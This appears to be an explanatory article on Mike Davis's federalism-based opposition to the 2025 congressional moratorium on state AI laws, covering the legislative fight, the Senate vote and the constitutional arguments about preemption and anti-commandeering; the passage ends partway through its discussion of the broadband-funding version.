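# Mike Davis's federalism argument against preempting state AI laws

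## Who Mike Davis is and what federal preemption means

Mike Davis is an American lawyer and Republican strategist, an ally of President Donald Trump and the founder of the Article III Project, a group that campaigns for conservative judges. In 2025 he became a prominent conservative opponent of federal preemption of state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Under federal preemption, valid federal law displaces state law. Davis helped defeat a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. He argued that states had to stay free to protect people from large technology companies while Congress offered no protection of its own. In March 2026 he endorsed a federal bill that would override some state laws.

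Whether that was a reversal depends on what he had opposed. Lawyers use "preemption" both for a federal law that replaces state rules with national ones and for one that removes state rules without replacing them. The dispute continues. In November 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described a new Congress that wanted to regulate AI and a president likely to veto anything heavy-handed.

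### From judges to technology companies

Davis made his career in political fights over federal judicial appointments. He clerked for Neil Gorsuch (a clerk helps a judge research cases and draft opinions), first on a federal appeals court and again in 2017, during Gorsuch's first months on the Supreme Court. He then became chief counsel for nominations to Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chaired the committee that examines judicial nominees. His biography at the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, credits him with leading the staff work for 30 hearings and overseeing the floor votes for 278 nominees, including Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Speakers mostly supply these biographies themselves, so the figures are probably his own.

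Davis started the Article III Project in 2019. Article III is the part of the Constitution that establishes the federal courts, and the group's launch statement was entirely about them. It set out to confirm Trump's nominees, defend the new judges from attack, and resist court-packing (adding seats to a court to change its majority). Davis began working on technology through another group he founded that year, the Internet Accountability Project.

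That group said it wanted "federal and state governments to rein in Big Tech", as VICE News reported in *GOP Activists Just Formed a Dark Money Group to Go to War*. This call for state action predates the AI dispute by about six years. The group chose to fight Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter over privacy, antitrust and Section 230, the federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Its senior adviser, Rachel Bovard, promised political cover for conservative legislators willing to take the companies on. VICE News gave the example of Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose bill Davis endorsed in 2026. Davis was still campaigning against the companies in April 2024, when he led a letter asking Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee to pass antitrust reforms and break up the largest ones, according to Townhall's *Mike Davis' Internet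 Accountability Project Calls on Senate Republicans to Break Up Big Tech* (2024).

Davis's hostility to large technology companies predates the AI fight, but it has had some commercial backing. Davis at first declined to name the Internet Accountability Project's donors. Then the software company Oracle disclosed that it had given the group between $25,000 and $99,999 in 2019, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Oracle funding dark money group Internet Accountability Project to fight big tech*. Oracle competes with Amazon and Google, and was suing Google over copyright at the time. The group filed a brief on Oracle's side in that case. Davis said the group confirmed the donation to make clear that Oracle had not paid for the brief (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

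The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Davis earned as much as $300,000 a month helping companies such as Walmart, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the property broker Compass with antitrust matters. According to The Washington Times (2026), which summarised the investigation, a former Justice Department official had testified under oath that Davis threatened to destroy Gail Slater's job as the department's antitrust chief unless she approved a settlement letting Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy its rival Juniper. Davis denies making the call, and the department maintains that it settles such cases on the merits.

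That merger joined the second- and third-largest suppliers of wireless networks for businesses, as the Democratic senators Warren and Klobuchar (2026) noted when they asked the department's inspector general to investigate its officials. Work of this kind is in tension with his public opposition to concentrated corporate power. It does not affect whether his reading of the Constitution is right, but it is a reason to judge his arguments on AI by their content and not by his reputation as a fierce critic of big business.

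### How American law divides authority

Congress can pass laws only under the powers the Constitution delegates to it, and the one that matters most for business regulation is the power over commerce among the states. State legislatures hold what lawyers call police powers, the general authority to make laws for the health, safety, morals and welfare of residents. A state therefore needs no clause in the federal Constitution giving it permission to regulate chatbots, while Congress does. The Tenth Amendment makes this division explicit by reserving to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal government nor denies to the states.

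Federal and state powers overlap a great deal. When federal and state laws conflict, the Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and obliges state judges to follow it. This applies even when the state law is a proper exercise of police powers. Chief Justice John Marshall held in 1824 that such a law, "though enacted in the exercise of powers not controverted, must yield". Justia's *Concurrent Federal and State Jurisdiction* quotes that line before describing how far federal legislation has since moved into areas once left to the states. The Tenth Amendment protects states less than it may seem to, because it reserves only powers that the Constitution did not delegate. Whether it stops Congress from blocking state laws on a subject that Congress itself does not regulate is a separate dispute, which the courts have addressed.

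Suppose a state passes a law to protect teenagers who confide in chatbots. Companies must store every conversation with a user under 18 for a year, so that parents can ask to see it, and the chatbot must remind young users every hour that they are talking to a machine. Congress then passes a children's privacy statute that requires the same companies to delete minors' conversations within 30 days. Because a company can't comply with both the storage rule and the deletion rule, the federal statute overrides the storage rule, and the state can no longer enforce it. The state can still enforce the hourly reminder, because a company can send reminders and also delete conversations on time.

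Lawyers call this impossibility preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, set out several other routes to the same result:

- **Obstacle.** Say Congress had let companies choose their own way of warning young users, because it wanted to find out what works. A company could obey the state's hourly reminder without breaking the federal statute, but the state would be taking away a choice that Congress meant to leave open. A court could set the reminder aside for that reason.
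- **Field.** Federal regulation of a subject can be so thorough that it leaves no room for state additions. The Supreme Court has held this of nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals, among other things.
- **Express.** Congress can simply write that no state may enforce a law regulating chatbots. Then the reminder falls along with the storage rule, although it conflicts with nothing.

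In all of these, a court tries to determine what Congress intended. As Adkins and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace laws within the states' historic police powers unless it makes that purpose clear, though the Court has applied the presumption unevenly. Congress can also add a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. Such a clause might spare generally applicable laws, such as a fraud statute, that cover conduct whether or not it involves AI.

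Express preemption has mattered most for AI. There was still no federal AI law in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026), so state AI laws had no comprehensive federal scheme to conflict with. Anyone who wanted to preempt them all needed Congress to do so explicitly.

### Replacing state rules or only removing them

In the case of the chatbot law, Congress could bar states from regulating chatbots and, in the same statute, order companies to delete minors' conversations, warn young users and answer to a federal agency that can fine them. Parents in the state would then have federal rules instead of the state's. The federal rules might be weaker or stronger, but companies would still have legal duties that an agency could enforce.

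Or Congress could pass a statute that only bars states, for ten years, from enforcing laws that regulate chatbots. The parent would then lose the state's rules and get no federal rules in their place, leaving only whatever protection older, generally applicable laws give. Some legal scholars call this "null preemption", and it has historically been rare.

Members of Congress have proposed both sorts. The 2025 moratorium was of the bare sort. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the House text as a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. By contrast, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing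 laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

A bill can do some of each. If Congress required only the hourly reminder but barred every state chatbot law, it would replace one of the state's two rules and simply remove the other. A useful test is whether the federal duties cover as much as the state laws the bill displaces. The House draft may fail this test in places. A state law requiring developers to disclose their training data might well count as targeting the development of models, and a federal duty about catastrophic risk would not replace it.

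Congress could also displace very little state law by setting a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. An advocate who valued state authority for its own sake would presumably ask for that. Davis instead objects to preemption without federal rules, which he calls "AI amnesty". He judges a federal bill by what it would do for children, communities, conservatives and creators, the four groups he named in the Article III Project statement endorsing Blackburn's bill. On that view, state laws protect people now, and Congress may displace them if it provides adequate protection in return.

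### What the states had enacted by 2025

Federal preemption could displace a fair number of state AI laws, though counts differ. State lawmakers introduced roughly 1,000 pieces of AI legislation in 2025 and enacted about 100, according to Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures PYMNTS reported. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 73 new laws in 27 states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted only measures that affect private companies' use of AI, and found 210 bills in 42 states, of which 20 had passed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

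Most of the thousand bills never became law. About 100 is a reasonable single figure for the year's new laws, but the count of 20 is probably a better guide to the burden on companies.

Many of the laws that passed dealt with narrow, concrete harms. The Transparency Coalition counted fifteen states that legislated against deepfakes in fraud, intellectual property theft and harassment. California, Maine, New York and Utah required safety protocols and disclosure notices for chatbots after reports of teenage suicides. Fewer laws were broad. California enacted SB 53, a safety law for AI developers, and Texas enacted the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, the work of a Republican legislator. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* lists both, along with a New York safety bill then waiting for the governor's decision. No state in 2025 passed a law as broad as Colorado's 2024 act on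 "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help make consequential decisions about people. The Texas and Utah laws matter for Davis because a federal ban would have overridden Republican legislatures too.

Companies wanted one national rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, summarised the argument that preemption would in principle spare start-ups and smaller firms high compliance costs, make the law clearer for businesses and consumers, and leave American developers freer to compete abroad. A firm that sells the same chatbot in every state would rather not build different versions to satisfy different laws. In November 2025, Trump also called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that the president of OpenAI, the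 maker of ChatGPT, helps fund a pro-preemption super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums), while the company's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism".

The wish for uniformity is a good argument for a national standard, but it does not show that the standard must contain any rules. Fifty states with no AI rules would also be uniform, and that would cost companies the least. The history of data privacy law suggests how this option gained prominence. For years, companies asked Congress to replace state privacy laws with a single national standard friendlier to industry, but Congress never passed one. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* observed in 2025 that companies had found another way to hold off the states on AI, through a ten-year moratorium in the House budget bill with no national standard attached.

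## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and Davis's case against it

### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

The moratorium began as a few paragraphs in a section about replacing old computer systems at the Commerce Department. A House committee approved it on 13 May 2025. In the version of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that the House passed, the ban covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems. The bill defined an automated decision system very broadly, as any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and so materially influences or replaces a human decision. Software that ranks job applicants would count, and software that picks the next video in a teenager's feed probably would too.

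The House exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. It also mentioned generally applicable laws, but only within a narrower exception for laws whose primary purpose and effect was to help AI spread, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. Read literally, that exception could not cover an ordinary consumer protection statute. A state could still have argued that such a statute does not regulate AI.

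The Senate could not adopt this text unchanged because Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but admits only provisions with a direct effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. His version of 5 June tied it to BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme. In later drafts, a state that accepted a share of $500 million in new BEAD money had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

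Lawyers disagreed about how much a state could lose. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed to a clause that would let the Commerce Department take back a state's share of the $42.45 billion BEAD had already committed if the state took the new money and then broke the condition, even by accident. They also thought companies could probably sue to enforce the ban. Cruz relabelled the scheme "voluntary" and a "temporary pause", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, found that a redraft of 27 June dealt with nearly all its objections about the older money, but Bullock and Arnold thought the problem remained.

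Making the ban a funding condition also weakened the case for it. Supporters complained mostly about California and Colorado. But California, with a budget of about $327 billion, could have given up its $1.9 billion in broadband money and kept regulating, according to critics cited by Adams (2025) in *Budget Bill’s Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States’ Ire*. Tutor (2025), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that smaller and often Republican states could not have afforded to do the same.

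### What Davis argued in June

On 23 June Davis took his objections to War Room, the podcast on which Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, urges listeners to pressure Republican politicians. RedState (2025) transcribed the main passages. Davis said that Florida and Texas had passed laws that made it harder for platforms to censor conservatives, and that under the moratorium AI companies "can just ignore those laws". He said it would be "open season" on conservative users, conservative media and American creators. The companies' next move, he said, was to "steal everyone's copyrights to train their AI machines", using competition from China as their excuse. He had made the same point about China to The Verge: "We don't have slave labor to compete with China."

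These arguments concern the consequences of a ban on state AI laws. Davis defended the laws by pointing to the people they protected and the companies they restrained. Whether the Constitution allows Congress to impose such a ban is a separate question.

His claim about platform censorship is partly right. Florida's SB 7072 and Texas's HB 20, both from 2021, restrict how large platforms remove or demote what users post. Platforms do much of this with software that classifies and ranks posts, so a company could have argued that both laws regulate automated decision systems. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, also written from Heritage, Cochrane (2025) read the moratorium's definition as potentially covering the recommendation engines of TikTok and Instagram.

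But the two laws that Davis treated as working protections were not legally secure. A federal judge blocked the main parts of Florida's law in 2021, before they took effect, and an appeals court upheld part of that order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026). A different appeals court sided with Texas. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings and told the lower courts to reconsider the cases by examining everything the laws apply to.

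That left the fate of both laws open, though the reasoning went against the states. In the majority opinion, quoted in CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Davis valued the laws for roughly that purpose. CCIA, a technology trade association, had challenged both laws. Seven weeks after the War Room broadcast, CCIA (2025) was still asking a court to strike down the Texas law, and the Florida case was still before the district court in June 2026. The moratorium would therefore have deprived conservatives of two laws that the courts might well have struck down anyway.

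Davis was wrong about how the moratorium would affect copyright. The ban covered only state and local laws, and copyright is federal law. The authors suing Meta and OpenAI over the use of pirated books could have continued their lawsuits. Federal judges would still have decided whether training on those books was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Davis thinks it is not, and he may be right.

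Creators still had something to lose, though less directly. Cantwell's list of threatened laws, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, included a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. An author could use that information to find out whether a company had copied her books. A performer who wants to stop imitations of her voice relies largely on state law, because copyright protects recordings and songs but not the voice itself.

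On China, Davis's opponents mainly argued that many different state laws would slow American developers down. "We're in a race with China", Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune, and he said a state-by-state system would only cause delay. Davis replied that copying without permission is no way to win that race, but someone can agree with him and still worry about fifty sets of rules. Tutor came closer to answering the argument when she wrote that the moratorium "doesn't stop China" and would instead stop states like Texas, Tennessee and Utah. In June 2025 no one knew how much delay the state laws would cause, since few of that year's new laws set binding rules for private companies' use of AI.

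Davis also accused the companies of wanting to "harm kids for profit", but others developed the child-protection argument in detail. Tutor counted 38 states that had extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and feared that the other twelve would be unable to do the same. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, said Texas could not enforce its new protections against such images. In May, forty state attorneys general from both parties had complained that the bill would block state laws without replacing them.

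The fear about abuse images looks overstated, at least under the House text, because making or sharing them is a crime and the House exempted criminal provisions. Civil rules were much more vulnerable to the moratorium. New York requires parental consent before a platform can show a minor an addictive feed, at least twelve states require parental consent or age checks for social media, and Maine had just passed a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Companies could have challenged all of these as regulation of AI or of automated decisions. The risk to such laws was the best argument against the moratorium, and Heritage and the attorneys general contributed more to that argument than Davis did.

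### Which laws are "generally applicable"?

Cruz and his supporters replied that the important laws would survive. Cruz's spokeswoman, Macarena Martinez, told Adams that the Senate text "contains no prohibition against a state's generally applicable law" on privacy, child online safety or child sexual abuse material. This was a better answer than it would have been in May, because the Senate drafts exempted general laws outright and dropped the House's condition that such laws promote AI. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, the think tank that first proposed a moratorium, listed what the institute expected to remain: laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and product recalls, and the ordinary right to sue for damages.

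So a company that used a chatbot to defraud customers would still have been subject to a state's fraud law. But states passed many of their AI laws to fill gaps in the general ones, and such laws are usually specific to AI. Some much older laws might also have failed the test of being generally applicable. Since 1981, Arkansas has banned automatic diallers for recorded sales calls. Cantwell argued that robocall laws like this one are not generally applicable, because they treat automatic dialling differently from dialling by a person.

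Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 shows how uncertain the line was. The statute, reproduced in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), gives everyone a property right in their voice and likeness, and it counts a simulated voice as a voice. Suppose a company sells an app built to sing like one Nashville singer, and a user releases a fake duet made with it, both knowing that she never agreed. She can sue the user for publishing her voice and, under a separate clause, the company for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce it. Unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that this covers voice replicas.

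Under the House text, a prosecutor could still have charged the user, because the text made an exception for criminal penalties. It is harder to predict whether the singer's lawsuits could have gone ahead. The text would have barred *states* from enforcing laws, and a private lawsuit is not obviously state enforcement. But the text listed "civil liability" among the burdens it was concerned with, so the company would have argued that her suit was barred too. Her lawyers could have replied that the exception saved any provision that carries a criminal penalty, including the civil claims under it. That reply works better against the user than against the company, because selling an app is not clearly an "unauthorized use" of her voice.

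Under a plain exception for generally applicable laws, like the one in the June Senate drafts, she would probably have kept her claim against the user, because the same rule would apply if he had hired a human impersonator. Her claim against the company is weaker. The clause nominally covers any "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology", but hardly anything except AI is built to reproduce one person's voice. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the ELVIS Act was "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" from the ban. He had a good case on the duet, but "unambiguously" was too strong for the app.

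Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, answered that the definitions were so broad that they created "too much risk" for the ELVIS Act, the state's privacy law and the state's ability to deal with unforeseen harms. Even if Cruz was right, Tennessee might have had to spend years in court establishing that its law survived, and singers' protection would have been in doubt in the meantime. Skrmetti also did not expect Congress to fill the gap in time. "Technology moves fast and Congress moves slow," he said in an interview quoted by The Washington Stand.

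### The compromise and the vote

Axios (2025) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws. On Sunday 29 June the two agreed on a five-year pause with a more detailed exception for generally applicable laws. The exception now listed examples, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's voice or likeness. But to qualify, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

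This was worse for the singer than the plain exception. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, published that night, argued that the ELVIS Act probably fails the new test because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They thought the punctuation suggested that the burden test applied to the whole list, though it could be read as applying only to the last item, judge-made common law. Her claim against the user might still have survived, since it burdens a person who released a song, but the test would catch her claim against the app's maker. More than 130 organisations objected that many recent laws "burden AI systems by design", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. R Street thought the change only added a few examples to an existing exemption.

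At eight on Monday morning, Davis called Bannon, who had thought the matter settled, and asked for the first hour of that day's War Room. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original," according to Nguyen in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, which The Verge published in July. He was wrong about the moratorium's length, which the compromise cut from ten years to five, but he had a point about its scope. The earlier Senate draft exempted general laws on data protection or facial recognition outright, whereas under the compromise their survival depended on how a court assessed the burden they imposed.

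On air, Davis called the provision "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" and told viewers to call their senators, according to an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar. He later said 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. He also texted Trump, who had reportedly approved the compromise. Davis advised him to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Trump made no statement.

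Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. She said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", three of the four groups that Davis later said any federal law must protect. She then filed an amendment to delete it, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. Cruz voted to delete his own provision and blamed its defeat on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader, among others. PBS News noted that he did not mention the Republican governors who had opposed it.

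The moratorium was less unpopular among senators than the 99 votes suggest. Once Blackburn and three other Republicans had joined the Democrats, the amendment had a majority, and the other Republicans had little to gain by defending a lost provision without Trump's backing.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Davis's doing. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Davis and Bannon had turned the vote, but Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her to back out. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* added that advocacy groups spent the same Monday sharing Arnold and Bullock's analysis with Senate leaders. The attorneys general had objected in May, and Republican governors had spoken out in the preceding few days. Davis probably mattered most at the end, by keeping Trump quiet and making a vote for the moratorium look dangerous to Republicans.

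Few of his allies wanted Congress to stay out of AI regulation permanently. Cochrane had recommended narrow federal limits on laws like California's and Colorado's. A week after the vote, Blackburn (2025) wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* that states had every right to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", and named her own Kids Online Safety Act as an example of such legislation.

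## Whether the Constitution forbids Congress to block state AI laws

Someone who said that the moratorium violated states' rights might have meant that Congress has no power to block state AI laws, or that it has the power but should not use it. Judges can strike down a federal law for exceeding Congress's powers but not for being unwise, so an opponent who only thinks the law unwise has to defeat it in Congress, as Davis did in July 2025.

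Davis argues that blocking state AI laws without setting federal rules is unwise. He does not appear to have invoked the Tenth Amendment or police powers in public, and his remarks suggest he thinks Congress can preempt state laws. On War Room he called preemption with no federal rules "disastrous", but he also told technology companies how they could get a federal law. "If they want federal preemption, they have to deal with those issues," he said of protecting his four chosen groups, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*.

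Other conservatives on his side did make the constitutional argument. *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence* in the Washington Examiner and *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act hides a big ugly AI betrayal* in The Blaze both base it on the Tenth Amendment.

### The argument from reserved powers

Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution delegates to it, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people.
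2. The Constitution delegates no power over artificial intelligence.
3. So Congress may neither regulate AI nor stop the states from regulating it.

Step 1 is sound, although both articles overstate it. They describe the Tenth Amendment as reserving every power not "explicitly" given to the federal government, but the amendment contains no such word. The Articles of Confederation, which bound the states together before the Constitution, reserved every power not "expressly" delegated, and the drafters of the Tenth Amendment left that word out. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice Marshall relied on the omission when he upheld a national bank, though the Constitution doesn't mention one.

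Step 2 fails for most AI products. A company that sells one chatbot to customers in every state, and runs it on servers in a few of them, is engaged in interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argues that the moratorium was probably unconstitutional, but concedes that Congress "clearly has the power to regulate AI".

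Some uses of AI are more local. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, imagines a Tennessee company making educational software for Tennessee schools and questions whether this involves interstate commerce. The House text covered only systems "entered into interstate commerce", so it may not have applied to that software. If it did, Congress could cite *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such growing could affect the national market.

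Her other example, a Texas bill that would have required state agencies to tell Texans when they were dealing with an AI system, is harder to answer. A federal ban on such a law would interfere with the state's control of its own agencies. The Supreme Court has been wary of such interference. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), it refused to read a federal telecommunications statute as stopping Missouri from restricting its own towns. Reserved powers are therefore a plausible ground for protecting a state's rules about its own use of AI, but not its rules for companies that sell nationally.

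### Orders to states: *Murphy v. NCAA*

A more serious objection is that Congress has power over AI, but the moratorium used that power in a way the Constitution forbids. Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not order states to make, keep or refrain from making laws. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018).

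A federal statute barred most states from authorising sports betting, though it did not make the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalised sports betting in 2012, and the sports leagues sued and won. In 2014 the legislature took the more modest step of repealing the state's old ban for adults at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The lower courts held that even a repeal amounted to authorising the betting, so New Jersey had to keep a prohibition it no longer wanted.

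The Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey. Justice Samuel Alito wrote the opinion, and Neil Gorsuch, for whom Davis had clerked, joined it. The leagues had argued that Congress commandeers a state only when it orders the state to do something, and that this statute only prohibited states from doing something. Alito called that distinction "empty". He wrote that the statute's effect was the same as if federal officers had been posted in state legislatures to stop the members from voting.

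Ordinary preemption also stops states from doing things, but Alito explained that it is lawful because Congress preempts by regulating private actors. Congress gives them a duty or a right, and state laws that conflict with it yield. A valid preemption provision must therefore exercise one of Congress's listed powers and be "best read as one that regulates private actors". The betting statute failed because the provision at issue gave no one a federal right to take bets and placed no federal restriction on anyone who did.

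The House moratorium provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" a law regulating AI. It addressed the states and gave companies no duty or stated right, and there was no accompanying federal AI statute from which a court could infer such a right. Just Security concluded that this was "not a close case". It argued that a federal right has to be more than a side effect of forbidding states to act, because otherwise any order to a state could count as preemption. Alito's closing lines also support the case against the moratorium, since he wrote that Congress could regulate sports betting directly but that each state was free to act if Congress chose not to.

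### Airlines and the reply to *Murphy*

*Murphy* also contains the best reply. When Congress stopped regulating air fares and routes in 1978, it kept states from starting to do so through the Airline Deregulation Act, which provided that no state "shall enact or enforce any law" relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. That wording is at least as much a command to states as the moratorium's, but Alito approved it and warned readers not "to be confused by the way in which a preemption provision is phrased". He wrote that the act in substance gave airlines a federal right to engage in certain conduct, subject only to certain federal constraints.

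A court could read the moratorium in the same way, as giving AI companies a right to operate free of state AI laws. Just Security objects that airlines remained under a comprehensive federal scheme, while AI has none. Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, written while he was a student at Yale Law School, disputes that this matters. He thinks broad preemption without federal standards would be a bad idea, but a constitutional one, for several reasons:

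- Congress can create a right without regulating anybody's business. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts, and set up no scheme for how they should make them.
- Courts already strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce when Congress has done nothing. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps for that reason. Congress should be able to do by statute what the Commerce Clause does by itself.
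- Adding federal rules would not cure an order to a state. Congress regulates gun sales extensively, but the Court still struck down a requirement that local police carry out background checks on buyers.

The last point is the most persuasive, because whether a provision is an unconstitutional order to a state legislature doesn't depend on whether the law also gives companies separate duties.

Riggs also considers a ban that covers only future laws. Suppose California forbids students to write essays with AI, Congress then blocks new state AI laws, and Montana passes the same prohibition afterwards. Montana's students may use AI and California's may not, so it is hard to say what conduct Congress has given Americans a right to engage in. Riggs answers that the right is not to be subject to a certain kind of law. The pause that Blackburn privately offered Cruz would have raised this problem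 because it would have spared existing laws, but the House text avoided it by suspending existing laws along with new ones.

The moratorium also differed from the betting statute, which made New Jersey keep restricting people. The moratorium would have lifted restrictions from companies, much as the airline act did, and a court would probably have upheld it on that basis. But the airline act replaced decades of federal regulation, and Alito described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints. A judge who gave weight to that phrase could ask what federal constraints applied to AI. Companies would have pointed to laws such as copyright and the federal ban on deceptive trade practices, which cover AI without mentioning it.

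### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Supporters of a ban had a closer precedent than airlines. In 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states for three years from taxing internet access and from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. For example, a tax discriminates if it applies to a sale over the internet but not to a similar sale in a shop. Congress kept renewing the act and made it permanent in 2016. The act is about as close to bare preemption as American law gets. Congress imposed no federal tax in place of the forbidden ones, and no federal agency has authority to issue guidance under the act, according to the Multistate Tax Commission's *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026).

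Goodman thinks the tax act is a poor model for AI. It dealt with taxes, which are easy to identify, on transactions that were plainly interstate, and its first term was three years, while the House wanted ten for the AI moratorium. She is right that the AI moratorium was far broader, but breadth mainly affects whether a ban is wise. If Congress can give internet sellers a right to be free of certain taxes, the anti-commandeering rule does not obviously stop it from giving AI companies a broader right. The June Senate drafts were closer to the tax act, since both allowed states to apply generally applicable laws that did not single out the new technology.

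But the act is a sound precedent only if it is itself constitutional, and *Murphy* put that in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) reported that some scholars read *Murphy* as applying to any statute that forbids state legislatures to act. Others think the act survives because it gives private parties a right to be free from specific taxes.

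In 2021 Maryland became the first state to tax digital advertising. When Apple, Google and Peacock sought refunds, the state argued that *Murphy* made the federal act unconstitutional. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court rejected that argument and struck down the tax. According to Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026), the court considered *Murphy* irrelevant because Congress has full authority over interstate commerce.

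That answer is weak because Alito accepted that Congress could regulate sports betting, so the betting statute's defect was not a lack of power over the subject. The tribunal needed to explain why the tax act regulates private actors. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Ad Tax on Constitutional and ITFA Grounds* (2026), whose author has a forthcoming article on commandeering, says the question "deserved more analysis". Despite its name, the Maryland Tax Court is an administrative tribunal, and its decisions do not bind courts in other states. Walczak, in *Maryland Court Strikes Down Digital Ad Tax*, welcomed the ruling but expected the state to seek review in the circuit court.

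### The broadband version

The Senate's BEAD version needs a separate test, because *Murphy* does not apply to an offer that a state can refuse. Congress can often use funding to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. Just Security accepts this too, provided the conditions are "non-coercive".

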